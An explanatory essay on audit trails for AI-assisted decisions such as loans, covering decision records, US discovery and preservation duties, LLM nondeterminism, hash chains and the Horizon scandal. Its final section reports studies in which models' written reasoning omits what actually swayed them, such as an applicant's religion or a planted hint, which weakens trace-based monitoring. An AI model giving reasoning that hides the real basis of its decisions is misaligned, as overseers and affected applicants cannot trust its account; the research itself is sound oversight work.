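# Audit Trails for Consequential AI Decisions, and Why Deployers Resist Them

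## What counts as a record of an AI decision

Lenders, employers, hospitals and public agencies now use AI systems to help decide whom to serve and on what terms. An audit trail is a set of linked records that lets an outsider later work out what such a system did in a given case, what people did with its output, and who had authorised the version in use at the time.

Suppose a woman asks a lender for a $15,000 loan. The lender scores her application using an AI system licensed from a software company, and she gets 41 out of 100. The lender's policy is to refuse anyone below 50 unless a loan officer sees a reason not to. The officer follows the score and refuses. A week later the software company updates the model. Three months after the refusal, the applicant complains and asks what happened.

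By then the model that scored her is no longer running. If the lender's staff run her application through the current version and get 55, they learn only how that version scores her. They may not know whether the old one would have given 41 again, whether it received the correct income figure, or whether the officer read anything besides the score.

Her refusal is a *consequential decision*, meaning one that materially affects a person's access to something important. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lists the areas that count: education, employment, buying or renting a home, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. Worse terms, such as a ruinous interest rate, can also count if they are likely to shut a person out. The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026 to replace an earlier, broader AI act, according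 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 and includes a duty to keep records. Colorado's list omits arrests and criminal charges, though a decision about someone's liberty is consequential on any ordinary reading.

Colorado's law can apply even when a human makes the final decision. It covers a system that "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. California's new rules, which start on the same day, are narrower. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, they cover only systems that substantially replace human judgment. A decision falls outside them if a person who understands the output analyses it alongside the other relevant information and has the authority to change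 the result. Whether they would cover a loan like this one therefore depends on what the officer did in the minutes before he refused it. Three months later, nobody can establish that without some record of his review. Colorado's boundary is not settled either. The state's implementing rules were still in draft in October 2026, when Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for a narrower presumption about when a tool has material influence.

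The software company in the example is the *developer* ("provider" in EU law), the lender is the *deployer*, and the applicant is the affected person. In Colorado's statute she is a "consumer", which also covers employees and job applicants. Each organisation holds part of the evidence. The lender knows what its officer did, and the software company knows what it changed in the update.

### Log, decision record, audit trail, explanation, audit

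A *log* is an automatic, time-stamped list of events in a system. The lender's log for the afternoon of the refusal might have one line for the arrival of the application, another for the scoring request and another for the officer's click on "refuse". Engineers keep logs largely to find out why software broke, so the scoring line may well record that the request succeeded but not the score.

A *decision record* is everything an organisation keeps about one decision: the inputs, the version of the system, the output, what the human did, and the result. The applicant's record would include the income figure the system received, which may differ from the one she wrote on the form.

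That record would name a model version, and three months later somebody has to find out what that version was. An *audit trail* links decision records to records of changes. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) define it as a chronological, tamper-evident record (one in which a reader can detect later alterations) that connects technical events with the approvals and waivers behind them. They write about language models, but the definition fits a credit model just as well. In one of their scenarios, which is close to the loan example, a bank offers its customers a chatbot for mortgage questions. Months later, a customer who followed its guidance learns from the bank's underwriters that the product does not suit her income. The bank's reviewers need to know which version was live, what its settings were, who approved the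 release and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. The researchers write that in many current deployments, these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

A bank can use an audit trail to establish the order of events and who signed off on them, but not why a particular customer received bad advice. To find that out, reviewers would still have to analyse the exchange and interview staff.

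An *explanation* is an account of why a decision came out as it did, and it may not match what the system did. The lender's letter to the applicant might give "income too low for the amount requested" as the reason. That could accurately summarize what lowered the score, or it could be whichever standard reason seemed to fit best. A lender may have a record without an explanation if it keeps every input and the exact score but doesn't know why the model weighed the inputs as it did. It may also offer a well-worded explanation without having any record that someone could use to check it.

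An *audit*, unlike an audit trail, checks a system's overall performance. The best-known kind in this area is the bias audit, which compares outcomes between groups. Suppose an auditor examines 2,000 past applications, half from women and half from men, and finds that the lender refused 300 in each group. The system passes on that measure. But suppose one of the 300 refused women is our applicant, and a faulty data feed had dropped a digit from her income, so that 52,000 dollars went in as 5,200. Her case moves the women's refusal rate by a tenth of a percentage point, so the auditor has no reason to notice it.

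A failed audit would not help her much more. If the lender had refused 350 women and 300 men, the auditor could report 50 more refusals among women than the men's rate would produce, but could not tell her whether she was one of the 50. Sharma (2026) makes the same point about job applicants in *What the Workday Case Reveals About AI Hiring Records*, noting that a vendor can pass a population-level assessment and still be unable to recreate any particular decision. Her own decision record, however complete, could not reveal a pattern of refusals against women, because finding one requires counting refusals across many applicants.

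A *model card* contains even less about her case. It is a short document in which a developer describes what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it is known to fail. Ojewale and colleagues call such documents static because people usually compile them by hand to summarise a model at one point of release. The card for the loan model might give an accurate error rate, but it would not include the cut-off of 50, which the lender chose, or the income figure that reached the model that afternoon. Some proposals call for more detailed records. *AI System Documentation* (2024), published by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency that had gathered public comments on the subject, quotes one commenter's proposal that deployers record what they deployed, what changed between development and deployment, and what problems came up. The lender could use such notes to identify the model that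 was running in the week of the refusal, but not to find out what the model did with her application.

### How evidence reaches a US court

If the lender's answer does not satisfy the applicant, she may sue, for instance for discrimination. She has little more than a refusal letter, but in a US civil lawsuit she can use *discovery*, the stage before trial in which each side may demand documents, data and answers from the other. A court can enforce these demands. Lawyers call material that can be demanded this way *discoverable*.

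In the federal courts, the limits come from a rule whose present wording dates from 2015. The Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* sets out the rule with its drafters' notes. A party may obtain anything that is not privileged, is relevant to a claim or defence, and is proportional to the needs of the case, even if it would not be admissible at trial. Relevance extends well beyond the applicant's own file. The drafters' examples, repeated from an earlier note, include other incidents of the same type and information about how an organisation arranges its filing systems, so the applicant could plausibly ask how the model scored other people.

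*Proportionality* limits what a party can request. The judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's access to the information and its resources, how much the material would help resolve the case, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. The drafters acknowledge that an individual plaintiff often has very little information while the other side has vast amounts, and they think it proper for the side with more to bear the heavier burden in such cases. That side also ordinarily pays its own costs of responding. In a dispute over a 15,000-dollar loan, a request for the applicant's own record and the model's change history would probably succeed. A request for every score the system had ever produced would probably draw an objection, and the judge might reduce it to a sample.

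*Legal privilege* protects some material from disclosure however relevant it is, chiefly confidential communications between lawyers and clients for the purpose of legal advice. A party that withholds something on this ground must still describe it well enough for the other side to assess the claim, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains. The lender's score of 41 is an ordinary business record and does not become privileged because a lawyer later reads it, but testing that lawyers direct may be privileged.

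In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that screening tools from Workday, a personnel software company, discriminated against them. Workday disputes this, and no court has found that it happened. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results to give legal advice. She also refused to order Workday to produce the applicant data it holds for its customers, since the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it. According to Strydom (2026) in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, that data is kept in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday is not free to open. Applicants who want it would have to pursue the employers, and Workday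 counts more than 11,500 organisations among its users. However, Sharma notes that the judge did compel Workday to produce certain employment and federal-contract compliance documents that bore on what it may have known about demographic disparities.

All of this assumes that the material still exists. US courts impose a *duty to preserve*. Once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, which may be well before anyone files one, a party must take reasonable steps to keep relevant information, and that can mean switching off routine deletion. Judges created this duty, and the 2015 amendments left it in place, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) confirms. A party that breaches the duty by destroying, significantly altering or failing to keep evidence commits *spoliation*, which *Amended Rule 37(e)*, an article in the law journal *Judicature*,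 ties to pending or reasonably foreseeable litigation. Courts can penalise spoliation, most severely where the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

Before that point, deletion is mostly routine. Organisations set a *retention period* for each kind of data and delete it when the period ends. If the lender deletes its scoring logs after 60 days, the applicant's log disappeared about a month before she complained. The federal rule on lost electronic evidence does not apply to information lost before the duty to preserve arose, so unless some other law required the lender to keep the log, it has done nothing wrong and she cannot obtain the log through discovery. With a period of 180 days, the log would still exist when she complained, and the lender would have to judge whether her complaint made a lawsuit likely. People disagree about how long the period should be. In proposals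 collected by NTIA, one law firm suggested three years after a system goes out of use, and a group led by independent music companies wanted at least seven. Discovery also does not require anyone to have made a record in the first place.

Most continental European courts have no equivalent of this broad exchange. Each side relies mainly on documents it already holds, though a judge may order the defendant to produce particular items the claimant can identify. A European applicant would depend more on rights outside the lawsuit, such as the right under EU data protection law to a copy of her own personal data.

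To belong to the group suing Workday over age discrimination, a person must show that they were "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by the company's AI. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in it, as Bot Mutiny reported in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The court has not ruled on that argument. A decision record for each application would do much to settle the point, whichever side it favoured. Ojewale and colleagues write that organisations often cannot reconstruct which version of a system was live when a harm occurred, or who approved it, and that in some cases nobody recorded the information at all. They argue from constructed scenarios and give no count, so it is uncertain how common these gaps are.

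## What a record must hold to reconstruct a decision

In the refused loan example, suppose the lender's licensed system works in two stages. A language model, a model trained to produce text, reads the applicant's bank statements, looks up her credit file and writes a short summary. A scoring model then combines figures from the summary with the income on her application form and returns a number from 0 to 100. Suppose also that the dropped digit imagined earlier was the error in her case, so her income of 52,000 dollars reached the scoring model as 5,200. A full decision record might look like this. The last column lists what a reviewer would lose if only that row were deleted.

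| Field | Entry for the refused loan | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input as given | Income 52,000 dollars; loan of 15,000 | Whether a wrong figure came from the applicant or the lender |
| Input as received | Income 5,200 dollars | Whether the data or the model was at fault |
| Data retrieved | Credit file and bank statements, as they stood that afternoon | What the system knew about her debts on the day |
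| Tool calls | Two credit-file lookups, with the details sent and the replies; the first failed | Whether the system looked up the right person |
| Model version | Scoring model 3.2; language model release and date | Which models to re-run |
| Prompt version | Full text of prompt 14 | What instructions the language model had |
| Settings | Values sent with each request; software and hardware versions | Whether a different answer on a re-run means anything |
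| Output | Score 41; full text of the summary | What the system contributed to the refusal |
| Threshold | Refuse below 50 | Why a 41 led to a refusal |
| What the officer saw | Score and summary, but not the income figure | Whether he could have caught the error |
| What the officer did | Opened the file for 40 seconds, changed nothing, approved the refusal | Whether a person judged the case |
| Authorisation | Names and dates for the release of version 3.2 and for the cut-off of 50 | Who answers for the system that ran |

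The record needs both income rows, the 52,000 the applicant submitted and the 5,200 the model received. A reviewer who saw only the submitted income and the score of 41 would probably conclude that the model scores harshly. With only the 5,200, the reviewer couldn't tell whether the applicant had typed that figure herself.

The record must hold the data the system retrieved, because the lender may get different data by looking it up again. A credit file changes, and three months after a loan decision it may show a missed payment or a cleared debt. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the system queries its sources again, from a controlled one, in which the investigator feeds it saved replies. If a live rerun of the loan decision came out differently, the lender could not tell whether the system or the credit file had changed.

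The settings row can be wrong even when it is filled in. Khatchadourian's own software logged a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models (temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is), but the requests omitted the temperature, so the provider's default applied. The software also supplied a standard answer whenever it could not find a valid decision in a model's text, and those answers looked the same as real ones in the logs. A lender can make both mistakes, so it needs to keep the settings it actually sent, and the model's raw output alongside the answer its own software recorded.

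The rows about the officer matter for the legal question of whether a human made the decision, and they are the hardest to fill in honestly. Ojewale and colleagues describe an imagined hospital where an AI assistant drafts visit notes and follow-up on abnormal test results starts to worsen. Reviewers need to know how often clinicians accepted a draft with hardly any edits. Such figures are useful across many cases but weak evidence about one, because the loan officer may have read the file properly in 40 seconds or left it open while he was away from his desk.

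For the last row, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want an identifiable person rather than a committee or job title. They would also record who challenged the decision beforehand and what resulted. They write mainly about the companies building the most powerful models, but they mean their questions for deployers too. In their view, a record makes someone answerable, but accountability also requires that the answer can have consequences.

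The record must also let a reader connect its rows. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a test on 44 saved runs of a system in which language models develop trading strategies. An automated auditor had the same number of lookups for each of three versions of the files. When the files were arranged by stage and linked to each other, the auditor found all the requested evidence and could replay all 44 decisions. It found 43.2% of the evidence when the same files were in no particular order and 27.6% when it had only the final files, and it could not replay any decisions in either case. The auditor was a language model on a fixed budget, so a patient human might have done better with the unsorted files, although an investigator at the lender would also have a budget.

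### Reading the record, re-running the decision, testing a change

The lender can find out what happened by reading this record. The income was entered as 5,200, the score was 41, the cut-off was 50, and the officer let the refusal stand. That may be enough to get the application reopened.

To re-run a decision, a lender needs working copies of whatever produced the score, as well as the record. Running the current version instead would not reproduce the original decision. Suppose it gives the applicant a 55, which is 14 points above her original score. If staff also corrected her income to match her form, they could not tell whether the new model or the corrected income caused the increase.

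Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, measured how much a routine model update can change credit decisions by itself. He fitted a simple credit model to real loan data, then refitted it with more data and left the code and cut-offs alone. On 1,937 applications not used to fit either version, the two were almost equally good at ranking risky borrowers above safe ones (0.7901 against 0.7899 on a standard scale where 1 is perfect). Yet 23 applicants got a different outcome. For one of them, case 2270, the estimated risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488. The policy was to deny at 0.55 or above, so a denial became a referral to a human. All 23 had started within 0.0161 of a cut-off. They were a small share of applicants, but a small error matters most for people near a cut-off.

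A third kind of reconstruction tests what would have changed the outcome. The lender would load version 3.2, keep every other input as it was, and replace 5,200 with 52,000. If the score rises to 63, the applicant was refused because of the missing digit. If it rises to 46, she would have fallen below the cut-off even with the correct figure. The lender cannot tell which is true by reading the record or by repeating the original run, which would return 41 again.

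Han ran this kind of test on case 2270. The preserved old model returned the original denial in all ten runs. He then changed one fact about the applicant at a time, and each of three changes turned the denial into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons. He could not have checked those reasons with only the new model, because its explanations might describe its own behavior accurately without explaining why the old model refused her.

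The lender may not be able to keep the old model because the software company owns it. Many lenders can also depend on the same supplier. Han examined 24.4 million mortgage applications from six US states between 2019 and 2023 and found that two systems, both owned by government-sponsored mortgage companies, handled between 77.7% and 90.0% of the automated evaluations each year. If a supplier of that size retired a version without preserving it, thousands of lenders could simultaneously lose the ability to re-run past decisions. Han's data do not show whether this has happened.

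### Why a language model may answer differently the second time

The scoring model in the example is ordinary software, and a preserved copy should return 41 every time. The language model that wrote the summary is less dependable. It produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, by calculating a probability for every possible next token and then, usually, picking one partly at random. Reusing the same *seed*, the number that starts the random generator, makes those picks repeatable. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, because the model then always picks the most probable token. One would expect either setting to make the same prompt produce the same text.

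For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which came up only 78 times. All thousand answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

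The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1. A model's probabilities come from very long sums, and a server divides those sums differently depending on how many requests it is processing together, which depends on how busy it is. So the applicant's summary could depend, very slightly, on how many other customers were using the service at the same moment. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can determine which one is chosen, and every later token builds on that choice. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed doesn't prevent this, because it controls the random picks and not the arithmetic.

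He's team rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the number of requests, and all thousand answers came out identical. The new calculations were slower. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. Developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later cut the extra time from about 61.5% to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs an exact result can force every request processed alongside it onto the slower method, which cut output by 56% in one test. It proposes generating text the fast way, then checking it and redoing the parts that fail. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) notes that two widely used serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, offered repeatable output by November 2026.

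A lender that runs an open model on its own machines can therefore get exact repeatability if it also keeps the software and hardware versions, because changing those may change the result (He). A lender that rents a model over the internet depends on the provider for repeatability. Han found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 now rejects requests that set the temperature. He also put 32 constructed financial cases to four successive Claude Opus releases over 185 days. The first two releases agreed on every case. The third usually gave a different, more cautious answer on about 3 of the 32, and the cases that shifted under the fourth were not the same ones.

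How often does this change a decision, and not just its wording? The measurements vary widely:

- Han sent the 32 cases to Claude Opus 5 a total of 960 times with no settings under his control. One answer differed from the usual one for its case, and it turned a clear credit approval into a referral. He treats this as proof that it can happen and not as an estimate of how often.
- *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) covers five hosted models built to choose between two answers. On 50 questions sent twice, four made the same choice every time and the fifth did so in 96% of cases. The probabilities behind the choices were less stable, and one moved by 0.111. A lender applying a cut-off to such a probability would see more reversals than those figures suggest.
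- Researchers sorting academic papers for a literature review ran GPT-5.4 twice under nominally identical conditions. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports that the runs disagreed on 94 of 1,131 papers, or 8.3%, although their overall accuracy was nearly the same.

Whether a model repeats its output evidently depends heavily on the task and the model. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested models on financial tasks at temperature zero and found that two small models gave the same output every time, while a much larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, did not.

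The lender can avoid much of the problem by saving the summary. An investigator can then feed the saved text to the preserved scoring model without rerunning the language model. Similarly, the replay in the trading-strategy test re-ran the validation and the tests on past data, but used a saved proposal to work out again what the system had authorised. The lender cannot learn from a saved summary how the language model would have described a different set of bank statements. To find out, it has to run the model, preferably many times, and report how often each answer comes up.

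Perfect repeatability also doesn't show that a decision was good. In another of Han's tests, a small language model at temperature zero gave the same answer in the same words every time for each of 32 real credit applications. It approved all of them, including 12 that his original credit model denied.

### From one decision to the whole trail

The loan record names scoring model 3.2 and the person who authorised it, but somebody still has to find out what version 3.2 was, what tests it had passed and what replaced it. Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail to provide this information, in three layers they call capture, store and use.

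*Emitters*, small pieces of code attached to the tools engineers already use, record events. When a training run ends, a test finishes or a new version goes live, the emitter sends an event. Every event has the same basic fields: an identifier, a time, the person or program responsible, the type of event, and the identifiers of the model, dataset and deployment concerned. Because events share identifiers, a reviewer can follow version 3.2 from its training data to the afternoon of the refusal.

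People's decisions go into the same stream as events. These include approvals, attestations (signed statements, for instance that the lender has a licence for its training data) and waivers, which let someone depart from a rule for a limited time or purpose. Suppose the lender's rules require a test on self-employed applicants before any release, and the head of credit risk lets version 3.2 go live without one for 60 days. The event would contain her name, her reason, the version it covers and the expiry date. Ordinary engineering logs tend to leave this out, and a month later the only record of the waiver may be in somebody's inbox. An industry can also add its own rules, such as requiring an approval event before every deployment event, which makes unapproved releases easy to spot.

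The store is *append-only*, so users can add entries but not change or remove them. The third layer is an interface where an auditor can select one deployment, put its events in order, compare two releases and export chosen records as evidence. The system can also log each export to record who looked at what.

To show that this could work, the researchers wrote a small open-source Python library. A few lines of code connect it to a common tool for training models, and another component records requests to a running model. Risk staff can enter approvals and waivers through on-screen prompts without changing the application. A checking function reads the whole log and reports the first entry that does not fit. The researchers leave it to future studies to test whether auditors would find the result usable, and they expect trouble with systems that generate millions of events or combine several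 models.

For the loan, the prototype has a more immediate gap. To protect privacy, it records mainly *hashes* of requests and answers, short fingerprints computed from the data, with an optional preview of the text. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that does much the same by default, and notes that its hashes prove what the tool sent and received, not that a re-run will match. With only a hash, the lender could perhaps rebuild the request with an income of 52,000 and conclude from the mismatched hash that something else went in, but it would not learn that the income entered was 5,200. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that the trail point to fuller logs under stricter access, which the lender would have to keep for as long as the trail itself.

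### When an AI agent takes the steps

An *AI agent* is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses its own tools. Suppose the lender replaces its two-stage system with an agent. The agent receives the application, passes the credit check to a second agent, asks an outside company's agent to confirm the applicant's job, and decides. The refusal now depends on perhaps thirty actions, recorded by three organisations.

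Each of those actions needs its own identifier and that of its *parent*, the action that triggered it. The job check is a child of the overall assessment, and if the outside agent queries a payroll database, that query is a child of the job check. A reviewer who finds a wrong payroll entry can then follow the parent identifiers up to the refusal. Without them, she has thirty time-stamped lines mixed in with thousands from other applications.

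The record must also show who authorized the agent to refuse loans, up to what amount and until when, and how much of that authority it could hand to another agent. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the standing instructions that agents carry out to be tied to a named person, because an agent may keep following them long after whoever gave them has changed jobs. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's results come from models, tools, stored memory, policies and people acting together. It therefore recommends recording policy versions, memory changes and human overrides along with the tool calls.

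Handoffs between agents are the weak point. In an example of Han's, one agent condenses an applicant's file, a second assesses the risk from the condensed version, and a third decides. If the second leaves out a source of income, the third may give a reason for refusing that sounds sensible but no longer reflects the application. Han derives that the record must hold at least as much information as a reviewer who knows only the outcome lacks about the process. If a refusal could have come about in eight equally likely ways, she needs at least three yes-or-no facts to tell them apart, since 2³ = 8. Meeting this minimum doesn't guarantee that she can reconstruct the decision, because a terabyte of irrelevant logs would also meet it.

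The record should also include how the agents were arranged. Han ran the same small model on the same 32 cases at temperature zero, both as a single agent and as ten agents arranged in layers. Each set-up made the same decisions every time, but the two agreed on only 16 cases.

Khatchadourian's experiments show how much a final decision can leave out. He ran agents repeatedly on invented financial tasks. In one task, on handling faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same recorded decision in all three attempts on 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In a case about a negative share price, all three attempts ended in "quarantine", but only the first also called for a human to step in. (His software also filled in "quarantine" when it could not find a decision, so the three attempts may not really have agreed.) A different order of lookups may be harmless,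 but a missing request for human help probably isn't, and a log of final decisions would not show whether the agent had made one.

When actions pass from one company to another, neither may be willing to share full logs. Ojewale and colleagues propose *signed pointers*. The job-checking company gives the lender a reference to the relevant entry in its own log, a few harmless details such as the version of its agent, and a digital signature that only it could have produced. An investigator can later ask for that entry and check that it is the one the company originally referred to. This works only if the company has kept the entry and agrees, or is forced, to disclose it.

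An agent should not be able to write to its own log. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a design in which a separate layer that carries the agents' messages produces the audit events.

### Making changes to the record visible

The applicant has another worry, which is that the lender could tidy up the record before showing it to her. The usual protection is a *hash chain*. A *hash function* turns any piece of data into a short code, always the same code for the same data. In a chain, the code for each entry depends on the entry itself and on the code before it:

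h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the i-th record, h(i) is its code, and H is the hash function. Ojewale and colleagues use SHA-256, a standard hash function that produces 64-character codes. A simpler toy version multiplies the previous code by 37, adds the number in the new record, and keeps the last three digits. It starts from an agreed code of 8.

The first entry is the income on the applicant's form, 52,000. Its code is 296, the last three digits of 37 × 8 + 52,000 = 52,296. The second entry is the income that reached the model, 5,200. Its code is 152, from 37 × 296 + 5,200 = 16,152. The third entry is the score, 41. Its code is 665, from 37 × 152 + 41 = 5,665.

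Now suppose someone at the lender hides the dropped digit by changing the second entry to 52,000. An auditor works through the chain again.

| Entry | Record after the change | Stored code | Code the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income on form: 52,000 | 296 | 296 |
| 2 | Income sent to model: 52,000 | 152 | 952 |
| 3 | Score: 41 | 665 | 265 |

The chain breaks at the second entry. If the culprit also replaces the stored 152 with 952, the break moves to the third, where the auditor gets 265 and finds 665. To hide the change, the culprit has to recompute every code from the altered entry to the end. (The toy function has a weakness of its own, since an income of 6,200 would give the same three digits as 5,200. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 to make such matches infeasible to find.)

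An operator who controls the whole log can use a program to recompute the codes in moments, and the new chain, ending in 265, passes every check. A copy of the old final code, kept where the lender cannot reach it, exposes the change. If the lender sends its latest code to an outside timestamping service every evening, the service holds 665 for that day, and no rewritten chain will produce that code. Ojewale and colleagues list this kind of outside anchoring as an option for stronger protection, but it seems closer to a necessity when the operator is the party under suspicion. They write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. However, if someone deletes the last few entries, the remaining ones still form a valid chain, and only a later code held elsewhere shows that the log was once longer. Even then, an operator who sends out a code every evening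 can rewrite that day's entries until the code goes out.

A hash chain protects whatever was logged, including mistakes such as a temperature of zero that the software never sent. It also can't reveal an event that nobody logged, because it is computed only from the entries that exist. If an engineer changes a score in the database without going through the logging system, the log will be wrong even though the chain is intact. The best remedy is another party's record of the same events. If the software company billed the lender for 412 scores on the day of the refusal and the lender's log contains 409, someone can look for the missing three.

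### Horizon

In the Horizon cases, the British Post Office was both the accuser and the keeper of the record. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who run local branches, used it to record their takings. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. Asian Trader's *Post Office changed Horizon data in branches last year inquiry hears* recounts that the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them on the system's evidence.

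Many subpostmasters objected that they had not made the entries. Some reported transactions when the branch was shut and nobody had access to a terminal, according to a document published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). The Post Office maintained that nobody could alter branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In 2015 it told a committee of MPs in writing that neither it nor Fujitsu had any function for editing or removing recorded transactions. Computer Weekly reported that it admitted otherwise only when it had to.

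The later admissions describe several ways Fujitsu could change the accounts. It could insert a "balancing transaction", which added an entry but could not edit or delete existing ones. The system logged these, and the Post Office knew of only one case in which Fujitsu had used one to correct a branch's accounts. A small number of Fujitsu staff could also edit the central databases directly. For those edits, a document from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry states only a belief that an audit trail would exist. In the Inquiry's *Remote access to Horizon Data*, the Post Office regrets not identifying this possibility earlier. Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report* notes that Fujitsu had no control over members of one support team who could change branch accounts remotely and hide the changes from subpostmasters.

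The field recording who made an entry was also unreliable. When Horizon recovered from certain errors, it reversed transactions automatically and could attribute the reversal to the user who had entered the original. The Courier reported that Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, told the public inquiry he had always known that Fujitsu's changes could theoretically look like a subpostmaster's, for instance if both were logged in at once. He objected to the word "tampering" and thought his colleagues had used their access responsibly to correct errors. He may be right about most of them, but a subpostmaster accused of theft had no way to check.

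A hash chain with its codes held outside Fujitsu would have exposed direct edits to existing database entries, but not an automatic reversal under a subpostmaster's name, which would have joined the chain as a valid new entry. To detect the reversal, the branch would have needed its own copy of what its staff had typed, kept where neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office could change it.

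## Whether a model's written reasoning shows why it decided

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose the lender drops its scoring model and has one of these read each application, reason in writing and recommend approval or refusal. Saving that text, known as a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, looks like an easy way to keep the reason for every decision. The argument goes like this:

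1. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers.
2. That reasoning leads to the answer.
3. So a lender that saves the reasoning has saved the reason for the decision.

The second premise has some merit, because the model's own reasoning is among its inputs by the time it writes "refuse". But the inputs also include the whole application, and the written reasoning can omit details that affect the answer.

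### A readable trace without the reason in it

A trace is *legible* if a person can follow it and *faithful* if it reflects what produced the output. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, give an example of a trace that is legible but not faithful. They had Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, act as a loan officer on synthetic applications. Two versions of one application had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and approved the other, without citing religion in either trace. It treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection, but as a concern outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval.

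One such pair is weak evidence, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers therefore compared 2,500 pairs and counted the reversals in each direction, which should be roughly equal if religion makes no difference. Instead, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 extra approvals in 2,500. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped.

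The same method found unmentioned influences in all seven models tested, across loans, job interviews and university admissions. In the loan task, five models favoured women by between 1.5 and 2.8 points, depending on the model and how the researchers signalled the applicant's sex. Two favoured applications written in a formal tone. These effects are small, and other details that changed along with the sentence may explain some of them. For most applicants, the stated financial reasons may well have been the real ones, but someone reading a single trace can't tell whether that applicant is one of them.

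A trace may also mention a factor that did not affect the decision. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote down an applicant's background and then dismissed it as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". That statement is weak evidence that the background had no effect on the decision, though it may have had none.

### Planting a hint and looking for it

In 2025, Anthropic researchers used a more controlled design, which *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, did so in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned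 it, so a long, thorough-looking trace is no more reliable than a short one.

Both of those models are now old. Young ran the test on 12 open models, most of them newer, asking each one 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. The share of those cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. Across all the models, the rate was only 53.9% for hints that invited agreement with someone's opinion. A loan file can easily contain such a hint, for instance a branch manager's note that the applicant looks like a bad risk.

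These percentages are less exact than they look. When Young judged the same 10,276 cases by three different methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The methods disagreed most about hints that gave an expert's opinion, which a trace may mention without making clear whether it affected the decision.

A lender that saves a model's final answer but discards its thinking would lose most mentions of the hint. Using a simple keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but in only 28.6% of the answers they gave afterwards. Even with both texts saved, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports no sign of the hint in 11.8% of influenced cases. A lender that rents its model may be unable to save the thinking at all. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) note that developers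 have reasons to withhold raw traces, including that competitors could train their own models on them.

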